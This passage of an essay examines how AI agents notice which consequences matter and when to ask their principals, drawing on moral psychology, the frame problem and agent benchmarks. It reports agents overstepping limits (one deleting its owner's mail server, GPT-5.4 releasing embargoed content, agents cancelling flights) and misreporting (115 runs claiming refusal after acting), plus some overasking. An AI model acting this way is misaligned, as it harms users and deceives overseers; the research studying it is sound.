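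The tired man seems to me a poor counterexample, since his case shows only that people with the right rules can still be inattentive. The shoelaces are a better but limited one. There may be endless features that can matter, but they all seem to matter through a much shorter list of concerns, such as promises, gratitude and harm. To connect the shoelaces to the promise, an agent with that list would still need to know about the promise and reason about it, but it wouldn't need any new value.

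McDowell's *Virtue and Reason* (1979) gives a reason to doubt that the work divides so neatly. His example is kindness, which takes more than sensitivity to other people's feelings. Sometimes the fact that counts is that one person has a right, even though respecting it will upset another, and someone who always spared people's feelings would get those cases wrong. A kind person therefore has to recognise rights too, and by the same reasoning any other consideration that can arise alongside feelings. McDowell concludes that nobody fully has one virtue without having them all. His argument is close to the collapse argument, though in different terms, and predates Yudkowsky's parable by 28 years.

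McDowell then argues that nobody can write this knowledge down as rules. However carefully someone writes the rules, cases will come up where applying them mechanically seems wrong even to the person who wrote them. So when a good person skips a pleasant party to comfort a friend, no ranking of concerns explains the choice. The person sees the friend's trouble as the fact that matters, and the party then stops counting as a reason at all. Only someone with the right general idea of how to live will reliably see situations this way, and McDowell denies that this way of seeing can be split into a neutral awareness of the facts plus a desire.

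If noticing what matters means seeing salience in this sense, it is no easier than settling what to do, because the person who sees the salient fact has already settled that. But flagging a choice requires less. In an endnote, McDowell describes an earlier stage, at which a person takes in all the facts that could be reasons, including how grave a risk is and how important the goal is. One of these facts comes to the foreground only afterwards. An agent that stopped at the earlier stage and asked would still have to recognise every sort of reason, since the argument about kindness applies to it too, but it would not have to know which reason should decide the choice.

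Nearly any fact could be a reason, so an agent that reported them all would again be asking about the dust. To decide which facts to leave out, it needs rough estimates of how likely each one is to matter and how much. It doesn't need a full ranking, but it needs more than Byrnes's simple concept suggests.

### People who notice and people who judge

Psychologists have tried to measure noticing a moral choice and settling it separately. James Rest divided moral action into sensitivity, judgement, motivation and character. Moral sensitivity is being aware of how one's actions affect others and what else one could do, and moral judgement is working out which action is right. *Taking the First Step Toward a Moral Action* (Jordan, 2007) reviews the tests of moral sensitivity. It opens with a recall coordinator at Ford who examined photographs of a burnt-out Pinto in which several people had died,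 and voted not to recall the car. He later wrote that concern for people had woken him at night when he started the job, and had faded while he was there.

One of the oldest and most careful of these tests is for dentists. Muriel Bebeau, Rest and a colleague had dental students observe a dentist's dealings with a patient, take over the dentist's role and explain what they would recommend and why. Raters scored whether each student had noticed the ethical issues, such as whether the patient could afford the treatment or understood their own condition. The students also took the Defining Issues Test, a standard measure of moral judgement. The two scores correlated at 0.51 among first-year students and at 0.24 among third-year students, though the third-year correlation was not statistically significant. The scores therefore shared about 26% of their variation in the first-year group and 6%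 in the third-year group.

Noise in the dental test probably doesn't explain the weaker link among the third-years, because the test was more consistent for them than for the first-years. But a correlation of 0.24 would be significant with about 70 people, so the sample must have been smaller, and the difference between the two years could be chance. A larger study, *The independence of James Rest's components of morality* (2013), used records from 385 dental students and found correlations between −0.08 and 0.34 among measures of the four components. These low figures may partly reflect poor measurement, since raters had disagreed so much about ethical sensitivity that the researchers had 120 randomly chosen portfolios rescored.

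These numbers are also hard to read as evidence about asking, because the Defining Issues Test has people rank ready-made considerations about standard dilemmas. It scores how they reason, and a good score doesn't mean they would make the right choice for a particular patient. The studies make it fairly plausible that someone can be good at moral reasoning and bad at noticing that a choice matters, or the reverse, but they don't show which is easier.

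Two other studies in Jordan's review counted how many ethical issues people noticed. In one, viewers watched a news story about a hit-and-run accident, then answered open questions that didn't hint at ethics. They mentioned about half of the story's ten general characteristics, but on average only 3.6 of the 11 ethical issues in how it was reported and 1.7 of the six groups of people affected. In the other, researchers asked medical students to list the ethical issues in a case. Second-years listed the most and third-years listed no more than first-years, even though the number of technical medical issues students listed rose with each year.

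The dental and medical students at least knew there were ethical issues to find. An agent halfway through a task is more like the television viewers, who thought they were giving opinions about the news.

### Language models and cluttered stories

Most tests of moral reasoning in language models show the model which details matter. Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) explain in *Discerning What Matters* that the writers of test cases leave out irrelevant details such as the weather and the furniture, use loaded verbs such as "steal", and end with a dilemma. Readers also assume that whatever a story mentions is there for a reason. A model that does well on such a case has shown that it can weigh considerations that somebody else picked out.

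Kilov and colleagues tested this by running the same experiment on two sets of 12 stories. The first set came from published datasets. For the second, they took unpublished everyday narratives, had GPT-4o remove the morally loaded language, and hid the relevant features among irrelevant details. Six language models and a group of lay people answered the same five questions about each story: which features matter morally, how much, why, what to conclude, and what further information would help. Nearly 600 people per experiment then compared pairs of answers and picked the better one.

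The results come as coefficients relative to the lay answers. A coefficient of 0.33 means that a model's answer would beat the lay answer about 58% of the time, and one of −0.35 that it would win about 41% of the time. On picking out the morally relevant features, they were:

| System | Published stories | New, cluttered stories |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.33 (58%) | no significant difference |
| o1 | 0.24 (56%) | no significant difference |
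| DeepSeek V3 | 0.17 (54%) | −0.14 (47%) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.14 (53%) | −0.35 (41%) |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | no significant difference | −0.21 (45%) |
| Llama 3.3 | no significant difference | no significant difference |
| Moral philosophers | not tested | no significant difference |

On the cluttered stories, the models did as well as lay people at giving reasons and drawing conclusions, but some were weak at noticing what mattered. Two models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash, were also worse than lay people at weighting the features. So some models settled choices better than they noticed what mattered, which is the opposite of the pattern that would support the reply to the collapse argument.

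I would not put much weight on the size of the drop. The researchers picked the best of several lay answers to each story, so the models were compared with something better than an average person's answer. They also recruited new lay people for the second experiment, so the baseline may have changed along with the models' scores. The new stories were unfamiliar, plainly worded and cluttered, and any of these differences from the old ones could be responsible for the drop. GPT-4o may have had an advantage in stories it had rewritten. The philosophers did no better than the lay people, which could mean that lay people are good at this or that the judges couldn't tell the difference.

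The models also date from 2024 and early 2025, and nobody seems to have rerun the experiment on newer ones. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) discusses the study but proposes a different measure, which has no human baseline and is based on structural conditions that a model's moral judgements should meet. It also cites other researchers' warning that a model can imitate moral reasoning without having stable commitments. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), an overview, still counts the recorded failures as evidence against robust moral competence in current models.

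Even the cluttered stories leave out much of the difficulty. A person chose what went into each one, whereas an agent working through a company's files or a camera feed meets thousands of details that nobody chose. The researchers also asked the models directly which features mattered morally.

### Programs that can decline to answer

Some versions of this question in machine learning have exact answers. In 1970 the engineer C. K. Chow worked out the best rule for when a classifier, a program that sorts inputs into categories, should decline to answer. Suppose the penalty is 1 for a wrong answer, 0 for a right one, and *d* for declining. If the program gives its best answer a probability of *p*, the average penalty for answering is 1 − *p*, so it should decline whenever 1 − *p* is greater than *d*. If *d* is 0.1, it should answer only when it is at least 90% sure.

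This is the rule for the cat with simpler penalties. A program that follows it uses the same probabilities to answer and to decide whether to decline, so it has no separate faculty for noticing. It will decline correctly even when it can't identify the right answer, as long as its probabilities reflect that uncertainty. But a program that assigns 99% probability to a false answer will not decline.

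Lihong Li, Michael Littman and Thomas Walsh set a stricter standard in 2008, which they called "knows what it knows" learning. Inputs arrive one at a time, in any order. For each, the program must either give an answer that is accurate to within a set margin or output "I don't know", after which it sees the outcome. With high probability, it must never give an answer outside that margin, and it may output "I don't know" only a reasonable number of times.

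Their example is a bar where one regular starts fights and another always stops them. The owner wants to predict whether a given group will fight, but doesn't know who the two are. With five regulars, there are 20 ways to assign the two roles. The program keeps every assignment that fits what has happened so far and makes a prediction when they all agree. When they disagree, it outputs "I don't know", and the outcome then rules out at least one assignment. It can therefore output "I don't know" at most 19 times, and its predictions are never wrong.

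Here noticing is provably easier than settling, since the program can identify from the first evening which groups it cannot predict, long before it can identify who starts the fights. But the guarantee holds only if one of the 20 pairs is correct. If two regulars start fights, none of the pairs is correct, and the program may make a confident wrong prediction, for the same reason that the robot with the wrong prior never asks about the stapling machine.

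Never being wrong can also take a great many questions. Suppose exactly one of 10,000 codes opens a lock. A program that always predicts "this won't open it" will be wrong about one code, while a program that must never be wrong has to output "I don't know" up to 9,999 times. Finding the cat among 10,000 effects is the same kind of problem.

### Unfamiliar things and important things

Another approach, called out-of-distribution detection, is to have the agent flag whatever differs from its training data. It appeals to designers because it seems to require only a record of that data, not knowledge of people's values.

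Even so, there are limits on how well a program can learn to detect unfamiliar inputs. Fang, Li and Liu (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, found a condition that any learnable case must meet and used it to prove that no method can learn the task in several settings. They add that some of the conditions behind these theorems may not hold in practice. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (2025) found that several of the negative results become positive under a weaker standard of learning, meaning the task becomes learnable. Even then, it can be unlearnable, including in some cases where familiar and unfamiliar inputs never overlap.

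The training data contain only familiar things, so a rule that flags some unseen object and a rule that ignores it fit the data equally well. When familiar and unfamiliar things look the same to the machine's sensor, no rule can separate them perfectly. For example, a sleeping cat may look exactly like the cushions in the training data.

Suppose someone solved all of this and built a perfect detector of unfamiliar things. It would still be detecting the wrong property:

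| | Matters to the principal | Doesn't matter |
|---|---|---|
| **Familiar** | a trapped cat | dust on the floor |
| **Unfamiliar** | lava, to a robot that has met only dirt and grass | a new wallpaper pattern |

The detector flags the bottom row. The wallpaper leads to a pointless question for the principal, which is tolerable. The trapped cat prompts no question, and making the detector more sensitive doesn't help. Because a cat in a house is not unusual, the detector would flag the new curtains long before it flagged the cat.

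To flag the cat, the agent has to learn from examples of what people object to, which means learning values. These are the broad, widely shared values Byrnes had in mind, and language models have picked up many of them from human writing. But the cluttered stories suggest that a model may have this knowledge and fail to apply it. Detecting unfamiliar situations is still useful as a second check, for cases nobody has written about.

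Neither alarm would go off for the cushion that belonged to the principal's late grandmother. It is an ordinary object, and most people don't mind if a cushion gets squashed. The agent can notice that this one matters only if it already knows something about this principal, perhaps because it once asked which things in the house were precious.

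## The frame problem and the consequences nobody thinks to ask about

The machine in the cat example began with a list of the 10,000 effects of moving six centimetres, with the cat already on it, and only had to decide which were worth asking about. A real agent has to produce the list itself. It can't work out every consequence of an action, so it has to pick out the ones that matter without examining the rest. Philosophers call this the frame problem, a name they took from a smaller puzzle in logic.

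### Rules for what stays the same

In 1969, the computer scientists John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described actions in formal logic so that a program could deduce their results. *The Frame Problem*, Murray Shanahan's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, uses two rules to illustrate a difficulty with this approach. Painting an object gives it the new colour, and moving an object gives it the new position. Suppose a program paints a red object blue and then moves it to the garden. It can deduce that the object is in the garden, but not that it is blue, because neither rule excludes the possibility that moving an object changes its colour.

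The obvious fix is to add a rule that moving an object doesn't change its colour, and another that painting it doesn't change its position. Most actions leave most facts unchanged, so nearly every pairing of an action with a fact would need its own rule. A program with 100 actions and 1,000 facts would need up to 100,000 rules, nearly all for facts that the action doesn't change.

Logicians wanted to replace these rules with a single default, that an action changes nothing unless there is evidence that it does. A program using this default deduces that moving an object leaves its colour unchanged. If it is later given the fact that moving an object into a pot of paint changes its colour, it has to withdraw that conclusion. Ordinary logic can't express such a default, because a new fact never cancels an old conclusion, so researchers built logics in which it can.

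The default assumption that things stay the same unless something changes them can allow conflicting conclusions. In a puzzle from 1987, someone loads a gun, waits, and fires it at a man. The default lets a program conclude either that the gun stays loaded and the man dies, or that the gun somehow becomes unloaded during the wait and the man lives. Later systems avoid such results, and Shanahan, whose 1997 book offers a solution, considers the logical problem more or less solved.

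Someone still has to supply the exceptions to the default. A program that used the default in the cat example would conclude that the cat is fine, unless it also had a rule connecting the machine's movement to whatever is behind the machine. Shanahan's example is a robot that takes a cup from a cupboard and updates its record of where the cup is. If a spoon was resting in the cup, the robot's record of the spoon's location is now wrong. The logic will handle the spoon correctly if the robot considers it, but it does not ensure that the robot will.

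### Three robots and a bomb

Daniel Dennett's *Cognitive Wheels* (1984) opens with a story about this wider problem. A robot called R1 learns that its spare battery is on a wagon in a room with a time bomb, so it pulls the wagon out of the room. R1 knows the bomb is on the wagon too, but does not work out that the bomb will come along.

The designers build R1D1, which deduces the side effects of its plans before acting. It proves that pulling out the wagon will not change the colour of the walls. The bomb explodes as R1D1 is starting to prove that the wheels will turn more times than there are wheels.

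Their third robot, R2D1, labels each consequence as relevant or irrelevant. It sits outside the room doing nothing. When the designers yell at it to act, it answers that it is busy ignoring thousands of consequences it has found irrelevant and adding each new one to the list of things to ignore, and the bomb goes off again.

R2D1 fails because it has to derive each consequence before labeling it relevant or irrelevant. Dennett cites the AI researcher Marvin Minsky, who pointed out that adding statements about relevance to a logical system does not stop it from drawing useless conclusions. The system still draws them all, and also concludes that they are useless. The robot needs to ignore most of what it knows and still examine the relevant part.

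More knowledge would not help R1D1. Dennett imagines that it has the exact probability of every effect it could detect, including a probability of 0.7864 that the wheels will make an audible noise and 0.997 that the bomb will stay on the wagon. It still has to find the second number among all the others. The formula for the value of information does not solve this problem either. An agent can use it to decide what to do about the bomb once it is considering the bomb, but an agent that applied it to every effect in turn would be doing what R1D1 did.

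The search takes much longer when a harm depends on a combination of facts. The machine's movement and the cat's position are each harmless alone. With 10,000 facts about a house there are about 50 million pairs, and a machine that checked 1,000 pairs a second would need almost 14 hours. Checking every group of three at the same rate would take more than five years.

### Fodor's argument that anything could be relevant

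An agent could avoid most of this work if each kind of action came with a fixed list of relevant facts. The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued that no such list exists. He compared the consequences of an action to evidence for a scientific theory, which can come from any field, so nobody can say in advance which facts will never count.

Suppose there is a note on the fridge that the neighbours are away until Sunday. If they always leave their cat with the principal when they travel, the note is a reason to look behind a machine before it moves six centimetres. But nobody would put the neighbours' travel plans on a list of facts about moving furniture.

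Fodor's argument is about how a machine works out which facts are relevant, not how fast it can retrieve them. A search engine can find every page that mentions both bananas and mandolins in a fraction of a second, so a machine can certainly have quick access to a huge store of facts. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, the search engine doesn't have to work out that bananas and mandolins are relevant, because the user types them in. The machine would find the note at once if it searched for "neighbours", but nothing prompts it to.

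Making relevance depend on the situation leaves the robot with the problem of recognising which situation it is in. Removing a cup from a cupboard matters when a robot is making tea because it can then fill the cup, and when it is cleaning the cupboard because it can then wipe the shelf. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher and early critic of AI, objected that the robot can recognise its situation only by picking out the relevant features, and that it needs a broader context to tell which those are.

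Some philosophers think these worries have little to do with the logicians' puzzle. Lormand (1998), in *Frame Problem*, called the philosophical objections only superficially related to it. Fodor's argument that any fact *could* bear on an action also doesn't show that many do, and people often overlook consequences and can still act. An agent that stops searching at a sensible point might do as well as people.

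Fodor replied that permission to stop tracing consequences early doesn't tell anyone where to stop. This seems a weak objection to building useful machines, since a rough stopping point may be good enough. It is a better objection to relying on questions, because an agent can't ask a specific question about a consequence it never reached.

### Two selections before every question

An agent deciding what to ask about has to choose which consequences to work out, and then which of those to mention.

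Suppose a principal asks an agent to tidy a company's shared folders. Moving a file breaks any spreadsheet that draws figures from it, and one of those spreadsheets calculates the payroll. If the agent never checks what depends on the files, it has no reason to ask about the payroll. If it does check, it may find 300 links that would break and report that "about 300 links will need updating". The principal approves, and on Friday nobody gets paid. In the second case the agent reasoned correctly and said nothing false, but it reported the payroll problem only as part of a total, where the principal would not see it.

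These failures need different remedies. More computing power helps with the first but makes the second worse by giving the agent more consequences to choose from.

### Letting the principal inspect the plan

A natural proposal is to leave the judgement to the principal, who knows what matters. The agent writes out its plan, and the principal reads it and approves or rejects it.

A complete plan is too long to read. If the machine described each of the 10,000 effects of its six-centimetre movement in ten words, the principal would have to read 100,000 words, which would take nearly seven hours at 250 words a minute.

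Even "every effect" has no definite meaning until someone decides what counts as an effect. Fodor made this point with an invented property. A particle is a "fridgeon" whenever his fridge is switched on, so switching off the fridge instantly changes every particle in the universe. Nobody would want that change in a report of the effects, though the description is true. People leave it out because their words reflect what they have a use for. Any list of effects is therefore already a selection before anyone shortens it.

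In practice, the principal will read a summary, and whoever writes it decides what matters enough to include. "Pull the wagon out of the room to rescue the battery" is an accurate summary of R1's plan. A principal who didn't know where the bomb was would approve it, and one who did could catch the mistake only by making the connection that R1 missed. A second AI writing the summary would still have to choose what to include, though it might make different mistakes.

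In the discussion under Arbital's *Task-directed AGI*, an article on AI systems that carry out limited orders, two participants disagree about a version of this proposal. One favoured an agent that tries not to affect things needlessly and reports any large effects it expects, so the user can check them. It would avoid some harmless things and ask some pointless questions, but he thought it would probably be a lot easier to build than an AI that knows everything humans value. The other saw little hope of formulating an order like "do no harm" without predicting what the user would call a harm.

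The cat example supports the second participant's view, since crushing a cat is a tiny effect by any physical measure. But the first participant was thinking of an AI powerful enough to remake the world, and a report of that system's largest effects would catch some of the worst outcomes.

Inspection works better when the principal can question the agent about the plan. If the principal reads "I will move six centimetres to the right" and asks "What's behind you?", the machine has one consequence to work out instead of 10,000, because the principal has judged which one might matter. This is probably the best argument for having people review plans. But the principal has to think of the right question, and Dennett notes that people often plan something like moving a piano, even walking through it beforehand, and then meet an obstacle they could easily have foreseen.

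An agent and a principal will still catch more consequences together than either would alone, provided they miss different things. If each overlooks one serious consequence in ten, and their oversights are unrelated, both will miss about one in a hundred. If they overlook the same things, both will miss one in ten. An agent that learned what to look for from human writing may well have human blind spots, which would bring the rate closer to one in ten.

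### How people manage

People don't get stuck working through irrelevant consequences as R2D1 did, so some solution, or something good enough, must exist. Part of it is habit. A driver about to reverse looks behind the car for children and doesn't consider the effect on the gravel. She hasn't compared the two; someone taught her to look for children, probably with a story about why.

In the 1970s, Minsky and Roger Schank tried to give programs something similar by storing descriptions of typical situations. In a restaurant, for example, a program would expect a menu and a bill, attend to those, and assume everything else was normal. Dennett thought this worked well while the world stayed close to the stereotype. When it didn't, the programs carried on like insects following a fixed routine, and a designer had to add a patch for each new case.

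Dennett suggests that people do better because they have a deeper understanding to fall back on. They also remember stories about other people's mistakes and check their progress as they go. An agent could imitate this last habit by asking the principal questions during the work as well as before it. *Realize What Matters* (2026), which applies a theory from cognitive science to how language models organise long texts, gives a reason to think this would help. According to the theory, what is relevant depends on the goal and becomes clear only through continued dealings with the environment. If so, even a very good list of questions drawn up in advance will leave things out. The machine may hear the cat only once it starts to move. But late questions don't help with actions that do all their damage at once, such as pulling out the wagon.

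Shanahan and the psychologist Bernard Baars proposed that brains avoid the problem by dividing it up. Many specialist processes run side by side, each detecting its own kind of thing, and put whatever is relevant into a shared workspace that the others can use, so no central process has to examine everything. This is a plausible way to organise the search, but each process still needs knowledge of when its subject is relevant, which the driver got from other people.

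### Whether language models have solved it

Language models learn from a record of what people have thought worth mentioning, so they may have picked up people's habits of judging what matters without anyone writing them down. Heylighen (2026) argues in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* that this lets them avoid the frame problem. A model that wrote a 500-word answer from a 10,000-word vocabulary by scoring every possible answer would have 10 to the power of 2,000 candidates. Instead, models choose the next few words from those that plausibly follow, and what is plausible depends on what the people who wrote the training text considered sensible and acceptable.

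Heylighen holds that values work as relevance filters, picking out the parts of the world that deserve attention, and that a model absorbs them along with its knowledge. He says a model asked to design a system that maximises paperclip production will never suggest feeding people into the factory, because nothing in its training makes that a plausible next step. An agent that put one goal above everything else would lose this filter and again face a vast number of possibilities.

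If values lead a model to the relevant facts, that supports much of the collapse argument. But Heylighen argues from how the models work and from invented examples, and the argument is weak for plans like R1's, in which every step is plausible. A sensible person might go to the room, find the wagon and pull it out. The trouble comes from a fact that appears in none of those steps. Choosing plausible steps protects an agent from bizarre plans much better than from ordinary plans with an overlooked consequence.

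*ProRAC* (2025) tests a method in which a language model works through a series of actions and updates its description of the world after each one. It reports that when an action changed several objects at once, the models sometimes updated only some of them, the same kind of mistake as forgetting the spoon in the cup.

In a more serious case from *Agents of Chaos* (2026), an agent was keeping a secret for someone other than its owner. It could have asked that person to change their password, but instead it deleted its own mail server, so its owner couldn't use the server either. The paper compares this to the frame problem and concludes that the agent didn't realise what the owner would lose. That may be right, but it is hard to tell from the outcome alone whether the agent missed the consequence or saw it and put the secret first. Either way, the owner could have objected if the agent had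 asked first and named the consequence.

Tests that look more favourable leave out the hard part, which is realising that a fact needs checking. Oka (2025, *Evaluating Large Language Models on the Frame and Symbol Grounding Problems*) asked 13 models to play a city guide directing someone to the library. The prompt listed ten facts, including an old café, mimosa in flower, delayed trains and an apartment building that could collapse at any moment. The models had to explain which facts affected the route and which they could ignore, then adjust the route when a path closed. Several of the larger commercial models scored consistently well. But Oka's prompt contained the relevant facts and told the models to look for them, whereas nobody had told R1 to compare the bomb's position with its plan.

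Millière and Buckner's survey, *The Philosophy of Language Models* (2026), offers material for both readings. Language models use an attention mechanism that weighs how relevant the other words are to each word. In "The student chose the class because it was easy", a model can work out that "it" refers to the class. But Millière and Buckner also report that models which solve advanced mathematics problems may still fail at slight variations on the question of whether a kilogram of metal is heavier than a kilogram of feathers. Critics see this as oversensitivity to irrelevant features of a task, a sign that the models rely on familiar patterns. People make some similar mistakes, as Millière and Buckner point out, so a failure doesn't show that the ability is missing. *Foundations of Artificial Intelligence Frameworks* (2025) holds that neither the older logical programs nor current statistical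 ones can overcome the frame problem.

Whether language models have solved the frame problem depends partly on what counts as solving it. Miracchi's *Updating the Frame Problem* separates the logicians' puzzle from the general problem of designing a machine that uses information to competently perform the tasks an intelligent agent can reliably do. By the general standard, there is no separate test for relevance, and a model can meet the standard to a greater or lesser degree. Language models seem to have most of what they need for common situations. They are less dependable when an important consequence follows from an unusual combination of facts, which is also when a principal is least likely to think to ask about it.

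### Starting from what people care about

R1 failed to connect two facts, while R1D1 could connect any facts but didn't know that a bomb matters more than the number of times a wheel turns. If the agent with the mail server really did overlook its owner's email, it failed as R1 did. Human writing presumably gave it plenty of evidence that people want their email to work. More knowledge of human values would not have helped that agent unless it also changed what the agent checked.

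Such knowledge can change what an agent checks. R1D1 started from its action and followed the effects outwards, which has no natural end. An agent could instead start from the things people commonly mind losing and check whether the plan could affect each one. With fifty such concerns, including pets, wages and access to one's own accounts, the machine has fifty things to check instead of 10,000 effects or 50 million pairs. If it asks whether the plan could hurt an animal, it will look behind itself. If the agent with the folders asks whether the plan could stop anyone from being paid, it will find the payroll spreadsheet. Some algorithms already limit their questions to the features that a plan touches, but someone first has to choose the features.

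Each check can still go wrong, as R1's would have if it had asked "Could this blow me up?" and forgotten what was on the wagon. The list also leaves out whatever is peculiar to one person, like the grandmother's cushion. But it does make the search short enough to finish, which is possible only because somebody has already put a good deal of knowledge about what people value into its fifty entries.

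## How well current AI systems judge when to ask

Most of today's agents are language models, and their sense of when to stop and ask comes from human writing, further training and their developers' instructions. Agents don't usually check their plans against a written list of concerns. Researchers usually test this judgment by removing a detail from a task and seeing whether the agent asks for it. In these tests, agents often guess when they should ask, and some ask when they don't need to. The tests reveal much less about cases like the trapped cat, where the request is complete and the danger comes from something nobody mentioned.

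### What developers tell their models

In the 2025 versions of its *Model Spec*, a public document on how its models should behave, OpenAI tells the models to weigh the downsides of a wrong assumption against those of asking. In an ordinary chat, a model should usually attempt a useful answer, state its assumptions and ask where appropriate. When it acts for a user, it should avoid unexpected side effects, especially irreversible ones. It should also report any side effects that are neither trivial nor already approved, ideally before they happen.

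Anthropic takes a similar position in the constitution it published in January 2026 for Claude, its family of models. Waiting for a person during a long task can waste a lot of time, so Claude should look for ways to keep working, such as asking a question and working while it waits, or making choices that are easy to see and undo. It should be especially careful before destructive actions, when a pause is most likely to be worth the delay.

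Both companies have more or less stated the value-of-information rule in words and left the model to estimate the numbers. A model that must report every nontrivial side effect has to know already that a little dust is trivial and a cat is not. Reversibility is easier to check, since a model can often tell that a deleted file can't be recovered even if it doesn't know whether anyone wants it. But agents take many irreversible actions that nobody minds, such as sending a routine email, so a model that asked before every irreversible action would ask far too often.

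### What a missing detail costs

Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) measured how much missing information lowers a coding agent's success rate. They took 500 real software problems, each with tests that check whether a fix works, and had GPT-5 write three incomplete versions of each problem report. Each version left out different kinds of information, such as the error message or the steps that trigger the bug. On a sample of 700 incomplete reports, the agent solved 23.7% of the problems, compared with 43.8% when it had the full reports.

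They then let a separate model question a simulated user before the agent started work. The simulated user was also GPT-5, and it held the complete report. On 250 incomplete reports, the results were:

| Who asked the questions | Questions per task | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 22.4% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 5.2 | 29.6% |
| GPT-5 | 5.1 | 35.6% |
| CLARITI, a small model trained to ask | 3.0 | 36.8% |
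| Nobody, but the agent had the full report | 0 | 41.6% |

CLARITI solved three more of the 250 problems than GPT-5 did, practically a tie, but it asked 41% fewer questions. Missing information had lowered the agent's score by 19.2 points, and CLARITI's questions restored 14.4 of them.

CLARITI is a small language model, with 8 billion parameters. Vijayvargiya and colleagues rewarded it for questions that the incomplete report didn't already answer, that were specific to the problem, that the full report could answer, and that asked for the most useful kinds of information. They judged usefulness by estimating how much each kind of information contributed to the agent's success. Error information contributed most, followed by details of how to implement the fix, although the margins of error overlapped.

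They also concluded that the information people most often leave out isn't the information that matters most, but their figures conflict. In their table of 112 real reports with serious gaps, 65% lack error information and 33% lack a description of the expected behaviour, but their text gives these percentages the other way round. If the table is right, people most often omit what the agent most needs, and the conclusion is wrong. The conflict doesn't affect CLARITI's results, because its training used the estimates of usefulness and not these frequencies.

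When the researchers removed the reward for answerable questions, success fell to 24.4%, barely better than asking nothing. They attribute the drop to useless exchanges cluttering the agent's working material. This is probably only part of the explanation, since GPT-5 Nano's questions were no more answerable, yet its agent's success rate was 29.6%.

This experiment tests *what* to ask much more than *when* to ask, because the question-writer runs on every task. CLARITI was allowed to ask no questions, and asked none on one problem where all of GPT-5's questions were unanswerable. The simulated user also had the complete report, while a real person may not know the answer.

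### Asking too much and too little

In *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) let agents decide whether to ask. They deleted details from tasks in three existing tests, covering software tools (MCP-Atlas), office work in a simulated company (TheAgentCompany) and code repair (SWE-Bench Pro). They then ran agents on the incomplete tasks to check whether each missing detail mattered. The final 285 tasks include some that the agents always failed, some with varying results and some that they completed anyway. Agents could use a tool to question a simulated user, who answered only questions about the missing details.

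Asking questions helped much more on some tasks than on others. Claude Opus 4.5 completed 47% of the tool-use tasks with incomplete instructions at least once in three attempts when it could not ask, and 78% when it could. It had completed all of them with full instructions, but only because the researchers had picked tasks it could do. On the office tasks, no model gained more than about 7 points from asking.

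The models differed greatly in how often they asked. The table gives the share of attempts in which each one asked at least one question:

| Model | Software tools | Office work | Code repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 97% | 87% | 81% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 73% | 48% | not reported |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73% | 79% | 11% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 63% | 18% | 12% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50% | 32% | 0% |

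GPT-5.2 asks too often. It asked in 97% of its attempts at the tool-use tasks, so it must have asked in more than 80% of its attempts at the fifth of those tasks that agents had completed reliably without the missing detail. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gained the same 32 points on the tool-use tasks with fewer than half as many questions. On code repair, though, frequent questions helped GPT-5.2, whose success rate rose from 69% to 91%. Gemini 3 Flash never asked and did not improve.

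None of these models asks at the right rate in every setting. Most rarely asked questions when repairing code, perhaps because an agent can often find a missing detail by reading the code, but GPT-5.2's gain from asking shows that they were missing useful answers.

Pu and colleagues also varied what they told Claude Sonnet 4.5 about the user. When told the user was waiting to help, it asked 266 questions over 300 attempts, and its average progress through the tasks was 25.6 points higher than without asking. When told the user was a busy executive whom it should interrupt only to prevent a failure, it asked 124 questions and gained 16.7 points. The 124 questions it still asked added about 0.13 points each, while the 142 it dropped would have added about 0.06 each. This is fairly good evidence that the model had a rough idea of which questions mattered, though the ones it dropped would also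 have helped.

A vague detail can mislead an AI system more than a missing one. In tests with Gemini 3 Flash, replacing a detail with words like "the file" often led to confident wrong assumptions. Deleting the detail may make the omission easier to detect. People often write vague requests like this because they know which file they mean.

The question tool may itself have encouraged agents to ask. Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, gave no such hint. They studied three deep-research agents, which search the web or scientific papers and write long reports with citations. To find out what people leave out, they collected 203 cases in which junior researchers had rephrased a question after reading an agent's answer. In 176 of them, the final question contained information that the first had lacked, usually about its scope, the precise technical terms or what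 the answer should look like. They then removed these kinds of information from questions in three existing test sets and sorted the agents' responses into three groups:

- Asked: the agent put a question to the user and held back its answer.
- Assumed: it recognised the gap, stated an assumption and wrote the report.
- Unaware: it wrote the report with no sign of having noticed.

"Unaware" was the most common response for all three agents. When they noticed a gap, they usually stated an assumption instead of asking. The reports covered less of what the original question called for, but their citations were as accurate as before. A user can therefore get a well-sourced report on a slightly different question, with nothing in it that looks wrong.

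In three of four conditions, reports with stated assumptions lost more quality than reports by agents that hadn't noticed the gaps. Agents probably noticed the gaps that were hardest to fill, so this doesn't show that stating assumptions does harm. Still, it suggests that OpenAI's advice to answer and state assumptions works less well for a long report than for a chat reply. A reader can correct a wrong assumption in a three-line answer in seconds, but in a long report they have to find it first and then wait for a new report.

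### Acting when they should have stopped

An agent that always asks will look perfect on a test where every task is incomplete. *AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this with 263 pairs of tasks. The two tasks in a pair differ in one detail of the instructions, the agent's surroundings or its tools, and the agent should do one task but refuse or ask on the other. It scores only if it gets both right, so an agent that always acts or always refuses scores zero, and one that chooses at random scores at most 25%.

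The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 59.5% of the pairs right. Claude Opus 4.7 got 59.4%, and the average was 45.7%. The models did the right thing in 81% of the versions where they should act and 59% of those where they should stop. A model that could do a task was no more likely to stop correctly on the paired version where it should stop, and if anything was slightly less likely to.

On tasks where a warning appeared only after work had begun, 74% of failures occurred when the warning was in material the agent had already read. GPT-5.4 read out a label marking a document as confidential and embargoed, then produced the protected content. Seven models cancelled a flight before noticing that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other. In 115 runs, the agent carried out the action it should have held back and then claimed to have refused.

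More knowledge of people's values would probably not have helped GPT-5.4 with the label, since it had registered that the document was confidential. It still did not stop, and the five steps of asking assume that an agent will stop once it notices a reason to.

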